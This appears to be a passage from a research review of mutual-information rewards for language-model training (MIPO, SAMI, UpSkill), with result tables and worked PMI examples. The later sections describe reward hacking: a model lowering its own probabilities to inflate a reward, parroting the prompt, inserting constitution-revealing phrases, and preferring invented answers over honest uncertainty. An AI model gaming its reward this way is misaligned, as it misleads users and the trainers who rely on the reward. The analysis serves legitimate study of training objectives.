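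Liao and colleagues report no measure of genericness or diversity, but they show several models' answers to one prompt, which asked for an instruction to be rewritten to cover more cultures and political views. RMiPO's model wrote an instruction that included at least three cultures and topics such as globalisation, while SimPER's model recommended keeping an open mind. RMiPO's answer is more specific, but this is a single example that Liao and colleagues selected.

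### A right prompt and a wrong one

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) builds PMI into the preference pairs. Its method, MIPO, uses no judge. For each prompt, the chosen response is the model's own answer, and the rejected response is the same model's answer to an unrelated prompt. MIPO then trains the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

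Suppose the tenant's question is paired with a request for a pancake recipe. Advice about deposits will often be the chosen response to the tenant and hardly ever the rejected one. "I don't know" could follow either prompt, so over many pairs it is chosen about as often as it is rejected, and the updates that raise its likelihood cancel those that lower it.

With enough data, the reward that best predicts which response is which is the PMI under the reference model. Substituting it into the KL-regularised optimum gives

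π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y)]^(1/β)

The model's distribution now ranks responses by log p(y|x) − λ log p(y), where λ = 1/(1 + β). Li and colleagues used the same rule in 2015 to choose replies. The specific reply to the tenant ranks above the generic one when β is below about 1.28.

Most of the experiments varied the user's context instead of the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for an explanation of random variables, and the context might mention a doctorate in mathematics or a seventh-grade class. The chosen response used the right context, while the rejected one used a random context or none. A larger model from the same family then judged how well each answer addressed the user's context. The table shows win rates on PRISM against answers that real users had chosen, counting ties.

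| Model | Context in the prompt, no training | Supervised training | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 72.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76.8% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 39.2% | 35.1% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 49.5% | 44.7% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 58.3% | 56.7% | 57.7% | 58.8% |

This is the best evidence that training on mutual information makes answers more specific, because the judges assessed something close to specificity. Supervised training on the model's own context-aware answers was not enough by itself.

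The gain nearly disappears at 7 billion parameters, but in a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B, four stronger judges preferred MIPO's answers to the untrained model's in 54% to 62% of comparisons. Nam and colleagues report the best result from several ways of choosing the rejected responses, which somewhat overstates MIPO's benefit. The judges were also looking for attention to the user's context, so an answer might have won merely by mentioning it.

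Answers also became slightly more varied. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a model's responses share, so it should rise if they drift towards boilerplate. It fell in all five models, from 0.310 to 0.256 in the smallest Qwen model but only to 0.309 in the largest.

For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the rejected responses came from unrelated prompts. The smallest Llama model's average score rose from 37.7% to 45.3%, close to the 47.6% it reached when trained with a reward for correct answers. The other four models improved by 0.5 to 2.6 points. When Nam and colleagues used random strings of characters as the rejected responses, the gains were smaller, so learning to avoid gibberish can't explain all the benefit.

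An unrelated prompt is probably too easy a contrast to discourage generic answers. "It depends on your contract and on local law" is a poor answer to the tenant, but it clearly fits the question better than a pancake recipe does. For a model to learn the details of the case, the wrong prompt should be another tenant's question. The experiments with contexts support this, since they worked better when the two responses answered the same prompt and only the context differed. But Nam and colleagues warn that if the prompts are too similar, the signal may become too weak to learn from.

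### Rewards based on the model's own probabilities

PMI can also serve as a reward during reinforcement learning. Nam and colleagues tried this with

r = log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x)

where c is the user's context and π is the model in training. On PRISM this reward did worse than MIPO with every model, and for three of the five it did worse than simply putting the context in the prompt.

One proposed explanation is that the model can exploit a reward computed from its own probabilities. It can raise the reward by lowering π(y|x), the probability of the answer when the context is missing, without changing what the user sees. MIPO prevents this by computing the reward with a frozen model. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison also changed the training algorithm from DPO to PPO, a reinforcement learning method that is often harder to tune.

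A combined reward, which added the mutual-information term to an AI judge's score from 1 to 5, beat MIPO by 4.5 to 5.7 points on all three datasets with the largest Qwen model (7 billion parameters). With the smallest Qwen model it did much worse than MIPO, perhaps because the judge was a frozen copy of the same weak model.

*UpSkill* (2026) uses a related method that rewards mutual information between the response and a numbered "skill" given to the model with the prompt. It rewards each token for being more probable under that skill than on average over all skills. This encourages the model to give different answers to the same prompt under different skills.

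In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) assign weights to goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They score the same response under the right weights and under wrong ones, and training makes it less likely under the wrong ones. Because the response doesn't change, its prior cancels exactly. The same idea could apply to prompts, by checking whether a reply is more likely after the tenant's question than after someone else's.

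### How a model could exploit PMI

The easiest way to get a high PMI is to repeat the prompt, which is useless to the user. Suppose repeating the tenant's question has a log-likelihood of −45 and a log prior of −80, so its PMI is 35. The last three columns show log π_ref(y|x) + PMI/β, which determines the ranking at MIPO's optimum.

| Reply | Log-likelihood | PMI | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
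| Generic | −12 | 2 | −11 | −10 | −8 |
| Specific | −30 | 25 | −17.5 | −5 | 20 |
| Repeats the question | −45 | 35 | −27.5 | −10 | 25 |

With these invented numbers, the specific reply ranks first only when β is between 0.67 and 1.28. With a stronger KL penalty the generic reply ranks first, and with a weaker one the repeated question does. The right penalty would differ from prompt to prompt, so a single β can't give every user the best answer.

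Something like this happened in SAMI. One constitution specified that responses should be "detailed and insightful", and the trained model introduced a pumpkin pie recipe as detailed and insightful. It also told a user that it could not suggest certain pranks "as per the constitution", though the user had never seen that document. The objective rewards both phrases because they reveal which constitution the model was following, but neither helps the user. Several of the sample replies also opened by thanking the user for the question, so training on mutual information did not prevent a new stock phrase.

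Rewarding mutual information also risks favoring rare or ungrammatical text, as happened when Li and colleagues subtracted the prior while choosing replies. In training, an error of a few nats in the prior directly changes the reward.

The methods limit this risk in different ways. In RMiPO, a bad estimate can move the margin by at most 1.3, and the judge's label still determines the direction of the update. MIPO takes both responses from the model, so both are usually fluent. SAMI stops training early because Fränken and colleagues found that longer training can produce "gibberish"; a KL penalty did not help in their first tests. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards single steps of reasoning. It averages its estimates over four wordings of the prompt, because any one wording can bias them, and normalises for length.

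Some answers are common because they are often right, as on the easy science exam that Holtzman and colleagues used. In open conversation, the most important case is an honest "I don't know". Suppose someone asks what a stranger has in his pocket. "I don't know" might have a log-likelihood of −2 and a log prior of −6, for a PMI of 4. An invented answer, such as "a train ticket to Leeds", might have a log-likelihood of −25 and a log prior of −45, for a PMI of 20. A reward based on PMI alone would score the invented answer 16 nats higher.

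PMI can be high for "I don't know" if a model uses the reply selectively. If the model gives it to exactly the 1% of prompts that it can't answer, its PMI on those prompts is 4.6 nats. If the model gives it to half of all prompts, the PMI is 0.7 nats. PMI therefore penalises overuse, provided that the prior comes from the model being trained. If the prior comes from a frozen model, as in MIPO, becoming more selective doesn't increase the reward.

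The best protection for honest answers is a separate reward for being right, with a small weight α on mutual information. At α = 0.05, the invented ticket gains 0.8 points over "I don't know" on a judge's five-point scale, so a one-point penalty for inventing would still leave the honest reply ahead. But PMI is summed over the whole response, and a longer invention could have a PMI of 60, which would raise its advantage to 2.8 points. A fixed weight therefore needs either a cap on PMI or a correction for length.
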